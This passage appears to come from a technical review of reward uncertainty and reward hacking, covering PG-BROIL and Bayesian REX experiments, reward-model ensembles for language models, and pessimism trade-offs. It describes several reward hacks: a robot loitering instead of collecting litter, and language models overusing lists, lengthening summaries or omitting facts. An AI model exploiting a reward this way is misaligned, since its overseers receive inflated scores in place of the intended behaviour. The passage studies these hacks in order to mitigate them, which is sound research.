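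Since advantages are linear in the reward, every update is equivalent to an ordinary update on one blended reward, and the blend changes as the policy changes. In the four-reward example with λ = 0.5, the worst tail consists of candidate b while the agent idles. The blend is then half the mean reward, (0.11, 0.84), and half b, (−0.6, 0.8), which gives about (−0.24, 0.82). This penalises survival and rewards shooting, so the agent has a strong incentive to start playing. Once it plays honestly, the tail is roughly half b and half d, and the blend changes to about (0.09, 0.48), which rewards survival slightly.

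These figures count only the part of b's probability that lies within the worst 5%, whereas the paper's formula counts all of it. Counting all of it multiplies the weight of the tail by 4.5 for the idle agent, so an agent trained with λ = 0.5 would behave as if λ were about 0.18. The error matters when there are few rewards, each with a large probability, and becomes negligible with many equally probable samples.

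Javed and colleagues found that training could become unstable when λ was close to 0. In one navigation task, the policy trained with λ = 0 had both a lower mean return and a lower CVaR than the one trained with λ = 0.2, although λ = 0 should give the best CVaR. They suspect the cause is the condition v_i ≤ σ*, which switches rewards in and out of the tail abruptly. But they got similar results with a smooth alternative, the entropic risk measure, which gives more weight to a reward the worse the policy does under it. (The same formula, with rewards in place of returns, appears in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026), which derives several penalties for language-model rewards from it.) The size of the tail, set by α, also matters, since changing λ had little or no effect on behaviour when α was 0.8 or below.

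### Three tests with ranked demonstrations

Javed and colleagues tested PG-BROIL on three tasks with very few labels, using Bayesian REX to sample rewards from the rankings. In TrashBot, a simulated robot should pick up litter in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. In Reacher, a robot arm has to reach a target, and a region of unknown value sometimes lies in the way. The third task is the Atari game Boxing, where the score is the number of punches landed minus the number taken.

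Behavioural cloning copies the demonstrator's actions, and RAIL is a version of GAIL that guards against unlucky runs. All three methods learned only from the better run in each pair. The "single reward" method, like T-REX, optimises the reward that best fits the labels.

| Method | TrashBot: litter collected | TrashBot: steps in grey | Reacher: steps in unknown region | Reacher: steps at target | Boxing: score |
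|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 | 2.7 | 11.3 | 39.9 | 1.7 |
| GAIL | 2.2 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 5.1 | −0.2 |
| RAIL | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Single reward | 2.6 | 1.2 | 28.4 | 16.8 | −15.0 |
| Bayesian REX, mean | 1.6 | 1.2 | 13.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 102.0 | 23.9 |

PG-BROIL did best on all five measures. The most direct comparison is with Bayesian REX, which uses the same posterior but trains on its mean. RAIL collected the least litter in TrashBot, which shows that guarding against unlucky outcomes does not make up for ignoring uncertainty about the reward.

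### How disagreement removed the TrashBot hack

The TrashBot rewards are weighted sums of three features: being in the white area, being in the grey area and picking up a piece of litter. One of the researchers steered the robot by hand to produce three pairs of runs. The first pair was meant to teach the robot that picking up litter is good, the second that being in the grey area is bad, and the third that combining less time in the grey area with more litter picked up is better. Time in the white area was correlated with being preferred, so the labels did not establish whether being there was valuable in itself.

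If a learned reward gives a positive weight to the white area, a robot can exploit it by staying there without collecting any litter. The single best-fitting reward put a large weight on litter but a small positive one on white, and the robot trained on it mostly stayed in the white area. The mean reward weighted white and litter about equally. Because a run lasts 100 steps, the robot trained on the mean reward could get almost its entire reward without picking anything up. It wandered all over the white area and sometimes slid into the grey.

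Many of the sampled rewards, however, had a negative weight on white. Suppose there are only two samples, with these weights:

| | White | Litter | Grey | Return for 100 idle steps in white | Return with 8 pieces of litter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 60 | 60.8 |
| Second reward | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −10 | −6 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.3 | −0.35 | 25 | 27.4 |

Under the mean reward, staying in white earns 25, and collecting eight pieces of litter adds only 2.4. Under the second reward, staying in white loses 10 and moving to grey would be worse, so picking up litter is the only way to reduce the loss. PG-BROIL gives the second reward extra weight because it is the worst case for a robot that loiters, and this strengthens the incentive to collect litter.

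The real posterior had a similar pattern. Among the 20 rewards sampled in one training run, the weights on white and litter had a correlation of −0.46, so rewards that put less weight on white tended to put more on litter. The rewards that exposed the hack were therefore also likely to favour the intended behaviour. This is a fortunate feature of the example, because if the samples that penalised white had also put little weight on litter, the robot would have had a lower worst-case return but no strong incentive to change its behaviour.

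Pessimism may also have helped by making training easier. In the table, the mean reward is also higher with litter than without, so a perfect optimiser would collect litter under either objective. This assumes a step on which the robot picks up litter still counts as a step in white; if it doesn't, litter would earn nothing extra under equal weights. Javed and colleagues believe the single-reward robot got stuck at a local peak. On that reading, the pessimistic objective gave the robot a stronger training signal as well as a better goal.

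### Reacher under changed conditions, and Boxing

For Reacher, the researchers provided five comparisons in which the unknown region was always far from the target and the arm never entered it. They moved the target around during policy training and testing, so the region was sometimes in the way. All the sampled rewards gave the target a strongly positive weight, but their weights on the region ranged from −1 to +1.

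Because there is no information about the region, its average weight should be close to zero, and the small positive value in the sampled mean may be an accident. Bayesian REX's policy still spent an average of 13.5 steps there because the mean reward did not penalize passing through. PG-BROIL's policy spent 1.7 steps there and slightly more time at the target. Avoiding the region had no downside in this case, since the arm could usually go around it. However, the test measures avoidance, and the demonstrations don't show that the region was actually harmful.

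Boxing has a clearer measure of success, the game score. The rewards were learned from three comparisons between four runs of a barely trained agent, using features that recorded whether the agent hit its opponent, was hit or kept its distance. Both the mean reward and the single best-fitting reward gave a high weight to landing punches and little weight to punches taken. Agents trained on them stayed close to the opponent and took many hits. PG-BROIL trained its agent to do well under both rewards that emphasized landing punches and rewards that emphasized avoiding them, and the agent won by an average of 23.9 points.

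### How far these results go

Each reward in the three tests had only two or three hand-chosen features, which included the ones that mattered. This is much easier than Atari with 64 learned features. Javed and colleagues leave training from raw pixels to future work. The TrashBot results come from ten training runs, but the Reacher and Boxing results come from only three each and vary widely. The standard deviation is 35 for Bayesian REX's 13.5 steps in the unknown region, and 13.5 for PG-BROIL's Boxing score.

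In TrashBot and Boxing, the reported λ (0.8 and 0.3, respectively) is the best of those tried. Picking it required knowing how well each policy really did, which someone using the method would not know. Since λ = 1 is the same as training on the mean, this choice can only favor PG-BROIL in the comparison with Bayesian REX. The gap in TrashBot, 8.4 against 1.6, is too large for this to explain fully. In a separate evaluation in the appendix, PG-BROIL collects 9.2 pieces of litter but spends 2.0 steps in the grey area instead of 0.1, so its success at collecting litter is better established than its near-perfect avoidance of that area. For Reacher, λ was 0.15, and the paper does not describe this as the best value.

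In TrashBot, the researchers also kept only 20 posterior samples. With α = 0.95, the worst 5% was a single reward, so the CVaR term was the worst case over the 20. Like a small ensemble, 20 samples can miss a hack altogether. If 5% of the posterior would expose the hack, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 samples does. Keeping thousands of samples would have taken little extra computation. Testing the trained policy on samples held out from training is also worthwhile, because the optimizer's curse makes the policy look too safe on the samples used to train it.

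More samples do not help if the posterior is wrong. One NeurIPS reviewer of *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) called misspecification of the prior the key issue and was not convinced that CVaR was the best way to adjust caution. In Seaquest, almost every sample favoured idling, so an agent trained on the worst 5% would probably have learned to idle too. In Breakout, a sufficiently cautious agent would have left the unfamiliar upper bricks alone.

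## Using reward ensembles to train language models

The rewards in the PG-BROIL tests had two or three hand-chosen features. A reward for a language model has to score answers to almost any request, so researchers use large neural networks and usually train a small ensemble of them instead of sampling from a posterior.

The policy is the language model, and one action is a whole answer to a prompt. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number. It scores each answer as a whole, so rewards don't add up over thousands of steps as they do in Atari, although a longer answer may still get a higher score.

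There are two common ways to use the scores. *Best-of-n selection* generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score, leaving the language model itself unchanged. Reinforcement learning does change the model, so researchers usually add a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from the starting model π₀. The training reward for answer y to prompt x is then

$$R(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

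Here β is the weight of the KL penalty, whereas in Bayesian REX it measured trust in the labels. Best-of-n needs no penalty because n limits the KL divergence from the starting model to at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.2 for 64 answers and 8.4 for 12,500.

### Three ways to combine the scores

An ensemble gives each answer several scores, and training needs one. The usual choices are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus c times the variance, where c is the penalty weight. Suppose five reward models score two answers, and c is 0.5:

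| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5, 2, 2, 2, 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.95 |
| B | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | −2.52 |

Four of the five models score A higher than B, but the mean selects B because one model gives it a very high score. Both cautious rules select A. *RewardUQ* notes that some methods discard uncertain answers instead of penalising them.

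BROIL applied its worst case to a policy's average return. These rules are more cautious because they work on one answer at a time. Suppose one reward model gives 10 to half of a policy's answers and 0 to the rest, and another does the reverse. The policy averages 5 under both models, but if each answer gets the lower of its two scores, the average is 0.

### Ensembles tested against a gold reward model

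*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested the three rules in a simulation. A *gold reward model* stood in for human judges, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. It labelled the pairs of answers used to train the learned reward models, and later scored the policy's answers. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, the policy 1.4 billion, and the learned reward models between 7 million and 1.3 billion.

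Each ensemble had five members, all trained on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. They differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the data. The researchers made one version of the training data with clean labels and another with 25% of the labels reversed at random, because human judges often disagree at about that rate.

With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, ensembles improved the final gold score over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the gold model's scale has its zero, so the shape of the curves is better evidence. Scoring answers by the ensemble's minimum or with a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation, but scoring them by the mean did when the labels were noisy.

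In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it. With a single reward model trained on noisy labels, eliminating it required a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered final performance.

With noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores rose about 2.5 times during training when the policy maximised the mean, but only about 20% with a variance penalty of c = 0.1. Without the penalty, the policy had been moving toward answers that some members overrated, which suggests why the cautious rules worked. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five in most cases, and ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

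### Hacks that every member shared

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, asked whether such ensembles are diverse enough. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the sample of text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run.

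The 25 reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed much more on answers that one of them had selected. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, its own score rose by 2.21 on average. Scores from other models with the same pretraining rose 89% as much, and scores from models with different pretraining rose 76% as much. Models that share pretraining therefore share some of their errors, and an ensemble of them will miss those errors.

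The gains from ensembles followed the same order. A larger reward model, trained on the same human labels, judged how often the selected summary beat one from the unmodified policy. The win rate was 85.3% for a single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90.0% for one with different pretraining, using the mean in both ensembles. The minimum was usually no better than the mean, except with the smallest models on the summary task. (To make minimums comparable at all, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to training that fixes each member's zero point.)

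Reinforcement learning exposed the limits. The next table gives the larger model's score for a dialogue assistant trained on the smallest reward models, with the mean as the ensemble rule. A lower KL weight lets the policy move further:

| Reward used in training | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Ensemble, shared pretraining | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
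| Ensemble, different pretraining | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

Different pretraining delayed the decline and made it much smaller. With larger reward models, the ensembles with different pretraining showed no such decline on this measure.

However, a good score from the larger model did not mean that the policy had stopped hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues examined the outputs and found habits that every member of the ensemble rewarded:

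- The dialogue assistant answered in lists about half the time. Only about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons were lists, and people had chosen them no more often than they had rejected them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post.
- Summaries of news articles, trained only to be factually consistent, became short and left out numbers. A summary with fewer claims has less to get wrong.

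In the news task, ensembles made little difference, probably because all the reward models favoured the same simple strategy. The same weakness appeared in Seaquest, where almost every posterior sample favoured the idle agent.

### Why the two studies reached different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that they only reduce it. Part of the difference comes from the labels. In Coste and colleagues' simulation, the gold model's preferences are correct by definition, and the added mistakes are random. Ensemble members may fit random mistakes differently, and the ensemble can expose those differences. Human labels also contain consistent tendencies that every member learns, such as a slight preference for longer summaries.

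The evaluations differed too. The gold model had learned from human preferences, so if it overrated long answers, the simulation would count a long answer as good. Eisenstein and colleagues looked for specific habits in the answers, which a single score can hide. They also had PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not seen the preference data, compare answers. It detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did, possibly because an evaluator trained on the same labels as the reward can share its mistakes.

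The more pessimistic study had the more diverse ensembles, so the source of diversity doesn't explain the gap by itself. The difference in diversity does suggest that Coste and colleagues would have found more disagreement if they had varied the pretraining. Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times. Later work, summarised in *UMM-RM* (2025), has mostly reduced the computing resources ensembles need by training several output layers on one shared network, training small sets of add-on weights (LoRA adapters), or averaging the members' weights into one model. LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. But members built on one pretrained network still lack the diversity that comes from separate pretraining, which helped most here.

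Both 2023 studies used models that are very small by current standards, so their numbers are mainly of historical interest. Work from 2026 has focused on why the rules succeed or fail.

### One formula behind the three rules

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives all three rules from one assumption. Let p be the distribution of plausible rewards for an answer. An imaginary adversary may replace p with a worse distribution Q, but pays a cost of β times the KL divergence between them. The cautious value of the answer is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

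$$\tilde r=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The best choice for the adversary is to shift probability toward low rewards, with Q(r) proportional to p(r)e^(−r/β). To make Q sum to 1, one divides by the average of e^(−r/β) under p. Putting this Q back into the formula gives a KL divergence of −E_Q[r]/β − log E_p[e^(−r/β)]. Multiplying by β and adding E_Q[r] cancels the two terms in E_Q[r], which leaves the *effective reward*:

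$$\tilde r=-\beta\,\log \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^{2}}{2\beta}$$

This is the variance penalty with c = 1/(2β). When β is very large, any change is penalized too heavily to benefit the adversary, so the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, the effective reward becomes the minimum.

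For answers A and B above, c = 0.5 corresponds to β = 1. The effective reward of A is 1.95, the same as with the variance penalty. For B it is 1.22, while the variance penalty gave −2.52, far below the lowest score from any member. Penalizing variance amounts to assuming that B's one very high score makes very low rewards just as plausible, which is true of a Gaussian but not of these five scores. Both versions still rank A above B, but the variance penalty can greatly lower an answer's reward because one member scored it too high.

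The paper recommends setting β in this formula to the weight of the KL penalty in training, so that c needs no tuning. With the KL weight of 0.01 from Coste and colleagues' experiments, c would be 50, whereas they found that a c of 0.5 worked best for best-of-n selection. Answer B would then get a value of about −509, while the exact formula gives 1.002, which is almost the minimum. The paper, which reports no experiments, allows β to differ from the KL weight, and it probably should when the KL weight is this small.

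With five ensemble members, the estimate of the variance has a typical error of about 71%, so the size of the penalty depends largely on chance. The derivation penalizes uncertainty only because it assumes an adversary. A Bayesian derivation in the same paper treats high reward as evidence that an answer is optimal. It gives the same formula with the signs reversed, so uncertainty adds a bonus of σ²/(2β).

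### When averaging evaluators helps

All these rules depend on the members making different mistakes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. Suppose J judges each make errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. If the judges' scores share a common scale and zero point, then

$$\text{variance of the mean's error}=\sigma^{2}\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \text{average disagreement}=\sigma^{2}\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

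If five judges make independent errors with σ = 1, their mean score has an error variance of 0.2 and their disagreement is 0.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error variance rises to 0.92 and the disagreement falls to 0.08, so the ensemble is hardly better than one judge even though its members agree almost perfectly.

As with posterior samples, the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all the judges give every list one undeserved point, their scores are the same as if lists really were one point better.

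Any error left in the ensemble's mean reward matters more when the highest-scoring answer is selected from a larger set. If the mean's error has variance v across answers to the same prompt, the selected answer's score overstates its quality by at most about √(2v log K) on average, where K is the number of answers. This bound assumes that extreme errors are no more common than under a Gaussian, and it leaves out any error shared by all answers to the prompt. Going from 32 answers to 1,024 raises the bound by about 41%, and v would have to be halved to cancel that increase.

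In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real models, four judges made such correlated errors that they were worth about 1.5 independent judges. With the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the test measured errors against another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error the other four share.

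A second test used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five judges scored them. Selecting by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer on 10.0% of 120 test problems, compared with 10.8% for both the minimum score and the uncertainty penalty, and 7.5% for the best single judge. None of the alternatives differed reliably from the mean. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points on average across the judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

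That gain is small compared with what was possible, since about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. The test was also unusually hard for the judges because the small model's answers were right only 3% of the time. The ensemble did more to reduce inflated scores than to find better answers.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach, which needs only one reward model, is to measure how unusual an answer is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) does this for best-of-n selection. It trains a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. The network should predict badly on answers unlike its training examples, so the method uses its squared error as a measure of novelty. It then subtracts the weighted error from the reward and selects the answer with the highest result. Training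 the network requires prompts but no human labels.

The researchers trained it on GSM8K and also applied it to harder maths problems (MATH-500) and to a varied set of reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard). The table gives the percentage of correct answers when selecting from 512, and the first column gives the reward model's best result with any number of answers:

| Tasks | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Novelty penalty only | Both |
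|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward model worked better than combining it with the penalty. On BIG-Bench Hard, the reward model was so misleading that it halved the accuracy of the combination. A novelty penalty limits how much a bad reward can distort selection, but it can't make the reward informative.

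The small network had to predict features the reward model uses. When it predicted the output of a random network instead, accuracy on GSM8K never exceeded 74.9% with 512 answers. Larger versions of the small network predicted the features with about half the error but selected slightly worse answers, because they also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The answer that the penalty ranked first was short, correct and in the right format. Preferring typical answers makes sense for maths problems with a fixed format, but it could reject a good answer that takes an unusual approach, much as the lower bound rejected the best Breakout player. It may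 also miss hacks like the overuse of lists, because a single list is not unusual when 8% of ordinary answers are lists, and the problem appears only when half of them are.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) also avoids an ensemble, but applies its uncertainty estimates during reinforcement learning. It estimates the uncertainty of each reward with conformal prediction, which sets the width of prediction intervals from errors on held-out data. It then uses these estimates to adjust how strongly each reward affects training with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. On three preference datasets, this led to less reward hacking than standard GRPO.

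### A Bayesian reward model with sparse features

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) tried to stop the reward model from learning the misleading feature. They write the reward as a weighted sum, r = θ·Φ, much like the reward in Bayesian REX. The vector θ contains the features of one answer, and Φ contains weights that apply to all answers. Bayesian REX fixed the features and sampled only the weights, whereas this model keeps a probability distribution over both and learns them together with the underlying language model by variational inference.

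The main defence is a prior that favours sparsity, rather than a penalty on uncertain answers. The prior requires every feature and weight to be zero or positive and favours values near zero, so each answer should activate only a few features, and the weights should remove features that don't help to predict preferences consistently. In about a quarter of the test comparisons, the researchers found that features favouring the wrong answer had weights close to zero, which corrected the ranking.

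With 40,000 training comparisons and 2 billion parameters, the sparse model correctly predicted 74.2% of held-out preferences. An ensemble of ordinary reward models reached 69.9%, and a single one 68.8%. With 400,000 comparisons, the figures were 77.0%, 72.8% and 72.1%. The ensemble was only slightly more accurate than the single model, and the sparse model trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the ensemble trained on 400,000.

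The researchers also used a test in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.488 for the ordinary model and 0.123 for the sparse one, even though the researchers had not specified length as something to ignore. This is the most direct evidence that the method can remove an error that every member of an ensemble might share, but it covers only one well-known error.

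The results from training a policy are less clear. GPT-4.1 preferred the trained version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in 50% of comparisons and the original in 22%, with the rest tied. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and on average preferred the trained version in 51% and the original in 31%. The experts differed a lot, with one preferring the original in 42% of pairs and the other in 20%.

On eight standard benchmarks, that model averaged 67.5 before training and 75.0 after, with nearly all of the increase coming from two question-answering benchmarks. A second model barely changed, from 62.1 to 62.3. These averages are calculated from the paper's individual scores, because the printed averages for both starting models are lower and don't match those scores. The human and GPT-4.1 comparisons were also against the starting models. They show that training on this reward improved the answers,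 but an ordinary reward model might have improved them too.

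## Deciding how much caution to pay for

*Forgone performance* is the true performance lost when a cautious rule gives up a good policy. If a test rejects a good finished policy, someone can still watch that policy play and overrule the test. Cautious training can also keep an agent away from useful behaviour that the demonstrations don't cover. In the BROIL paper, Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. This loss is harder to notice because nobody sees the better policy. Extreme caution can also make training unstable, and the resulting policy may be worse on average without being any safer.

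### The price in five Atari games

The Bayesian REX results allow a direct measurement of the first loss. Suppose someone has to pick one of the policies that Brown and colleagues tested in each game, using either the mean return or the 5% lower bound, before any correction with new rankings. The table gives the true score of the policy they would pick:

| Game | Best policy tested | Picked by mean return | Picked by 5% lower bound |
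|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,587 | 0 (no-op) | 2,587 (D) |
| Breakout | 401 | 401 (MAP) | 41 (D) |
| Enduro | 497 | 497 | 497 |
| Seaquest | 888 | 0 (no-op) | 0 (no-op) |
| Space Invaders | 1,144 | 1,144 | 1,144 |

Choosing cautiously, by the bound, loses 90% of the available score in Breakout but avoids a policy that scores nothing in Beam Rider. On average over the five games, the mean rule gets 60% of the best available score and the bound gets 62%.

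That near tie depends on the idle agent being among the candidates. Without that agent, the mean rule picks the best policy in four games and loses less than 2% in Seaquest, while the bound still loses 90% in Breakout. The Beam Rider test also left out the two policies trained with Bayesian REX, which score over 5,000, so we can't tell from it whether the bound would have rejected them.

The two rules disagree only in Beam Rider and Breakout. If each future disagreement resembled one of these two, the bound would do better on average as long as fewer than about 53% were false alarms like Breakout's. This assumes that a hacked policy has no value but does no harm. If using one also did damage equal to nine times a good policy's score, the bound would do better until false alarms reached about 92%.

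### Trade-off curves when the uncertainty is known

In training, the mean weight λ sets the amount of caution. In the cleanest tests of λ, the agent gets a known distribution over rewards instead of demonstrations, so errors in learning the reward can't affect the result.

Brown and colleagues tested BROIL on a standard problem about replacing machine parts. A machine ages through four stages, and at each one the factory either replaces parts or does nothing. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially for an old machine. They sampled 2,000 possible reward functions and set α to 0.99, so CVaR was the average over the worst 20 of them.

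With λ = 1, the best policy never replaces parts. As λ falls, it starts to replace them some of the time, and with λ = 0 it always replaces them at the last stage and sometimes at the two stages before. Brown and colleagues describe the resulting loss in expected return as small and the gain in CVaR as large. Because a linear program finds the exact optimum, lowering λ cannot reduce CVaR on the sampled rewards.

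Javed and colleagues ran similar tests of PG-BROIL on three control tasks. In CartPole, an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and the reward is the cart's position multiplied by an unknown number b between −1 and 0.2. Keeping the cart left of centre earns reward under most values of b but loses reward under the highest one. In Reacher, a robot arm in a red region has an 80% chance of a bonus of 2 and a 10% chance of a penalty of 2.

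In Pointmass, a robot travels to a goal and can take a short cut over grey ground. Each step there changes the reward by an unknown amount:

| Effect of a step on grey ground | −500 | −40 | 0 | +40 | +50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% |

The average is +5, so a robot that maximises mean return should cross, despite a 5% chance of losing 500 per step. (The printed reward formula subtracts these amounts instead of adding them, which would make crossing bad on average. The figures here follow the accompanying text.)

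These priors make it possible to calculate the λ at which a risk becomes worth taking. If the risky choice adds m to the mean and takes t from CVaR, it improves the BROIL objective when λm > (1 − λ)t, or

$$\lambda>\frac{t}{m+t}$$

| Task | Risky choice | Effect on mean | Effect on CVaR | Worth taking if λ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | One unit left of centre | +0.4 | −0.2 | 0.33 |
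| Reacher | A step in the red region | +1.4 | −2 | 0.59 |
| Pointmass | A step on grey ground | +5 | −500 | 0.99 |

With a λ of 0.5, the agent would therefore take the risk in CartPole but not in the other two tasks, so a λ that worked well in one task is a poor guide for another. PG-BROIL's training rule also shifts the threshold in CartPole to about 0.59, because it counts the worst reward's full 14% probability as part of the worst 5%.

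The trained policies mostly behaved as expected. Lowering λ raised CVaR and reduced the mean return in CartPole and Pointmass, and in Reacher the arm entered the red region in fewer episodes. The Pointmass robot drove straight across the grey ground when λ was high and took a longer path around nearly all of it when λ was low. With λ = 0.45 it still crossed some of the grey, although the threshold is 0.99. This may be because the table ignores the distance saved by the short cut, but imperfect training could also be responsible.

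Pointmass is also the navigation task mentioned earlier, in which λ = 0 gave a worse mean and CVaR than λ = 0.2. With λ = 0, once some runs touch the grey ground, the updates depend entirely on the reward that subtracts 500 for each step there. A few accidental steps may then outweigh everything else the robot needs to learn. Javed and colleagues did not find this reversal in CartPole.

### The cost of taking the minimum

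An ensemble's minimum score has no λ to adjust. Coste and colleagues warn that it "can sometimes result in a performance penalty" because it is so conservative. In their reinforcement-learning tests, however, training on the minimum always matched or beat training on a single reward model, at every weight of the KL penalty. The minimum's caution could still have reduced performance, because a less cautious rule might have done better than both.

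Scoring each answer by the lowest reward in an ensemble should mainly penalize unfamiliar answers, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose five reward models make independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ. Their minimum is then on average 1.16σ below the true value. If σ is the same for every answer, all scores fall equally on average, so the ranking of average scores doesn't change. But if σ is 0.2 for a familiar answer and 1 for an unfamiliar one, the unfamiliar answer has to be about 0.93 better to reach the same average minimum. With 20 models, it would have to be about 1.5 better. Adding models therefore makes this rule more cautious, even if that isn't why they were added.

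### When pessimism undervalues a good choice

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) examines this loss in language models trained on a fixed set of preferences. It focuses on methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In what the paper calls Type I reward hacking, a poor answer that appears rarely in the data looks good by chance. In Type II, a good answer that appears rarely looks bad by chance, and training makes the model less likely to give it. Type II isn't reward hacking by the definition used so far, but it is a form of forgone performance.

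The proofs use a problem with three possible answers, each worth between 0 and 1. If one answer is worth 1 more than another, the Bradley-Terry model still gives the worse one a 27% chance of winning a comparison. When a pair appears only once, there is no second label to correct a wrong one. In the Type I example, DPO and three related methods lose more than 0.15 of true reward with a probability of at least 10%, however large the dataset. In the Type II example, the starting model is already the best one possible, and training makes it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. Most of these methods include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, but this prevents neither failure.

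Rashidinejad and Tian then test their own pessimistic method, POWER, which trains the policy against an adversarial reward. This reward must fit the comparisons but otherwise makes the policy look as bad as possible. POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example. In the Type II example it loses more than 0.2, because its guarantee covers only policies that the data represent well, and the good answer is rare in this example's data.

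Their remedy falls back on the starting model where data are scarce, instead of assuming the worst. During training, it gradually moves each label towards the value at which the label no longer changes the model. Suppose the starting model gives the worse of two answers a 27% chance of being preferred, and that answer wins their only comparison. The label starts at 1 and moves towards 0.27. If the pair appears often, the model learns faster than the label moves and ends up matching the observed preferences. This helps only if the starting model is good on the rare answers.

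Rashidinejad and Tian tested the method on 8-billion-parameter models in four setups that differed in the data and the starting model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, adding the moving labels to POWER raised the length-adjusted win rate by 2 to 4 points in every setup. In one setup it rose from 43.5% to 47.2%, compared with 40.9% for DPO. One rival scored slightly higher than the combined method on a second benchmark in one setup. We also can't tell from win rates whether the gain came from rescuing undervalued answers. The results on school maths problems are more relevant. The combined method kept or improved the starting model's accuracy in every setup, while SimPO, a variant of DPO, sometimes reduced it a lot.

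### Conservative training followed by more hacking

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that a cautious start can increase reward hacking later. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO, changing only β, which sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. They then trained each copy further on the average score of three small reward models and measured its true performance by accuracy on maths problems.

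To measure hacking, they divided the learned reward and the accuracy by their starting values and subtracted the second from the first. The total damage is the area under this gap, counting only the periods when it is positive:

| β in the first stage | Hacking damage | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

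According to Sahoo and colleagues, the increase occurs because a high β makes the model's answers less varied, which makes the reward models disagree more about them, and further training then exploits the disagreement. They recommend a moderate β of about 1.08, based on a curve fitted to the three results.

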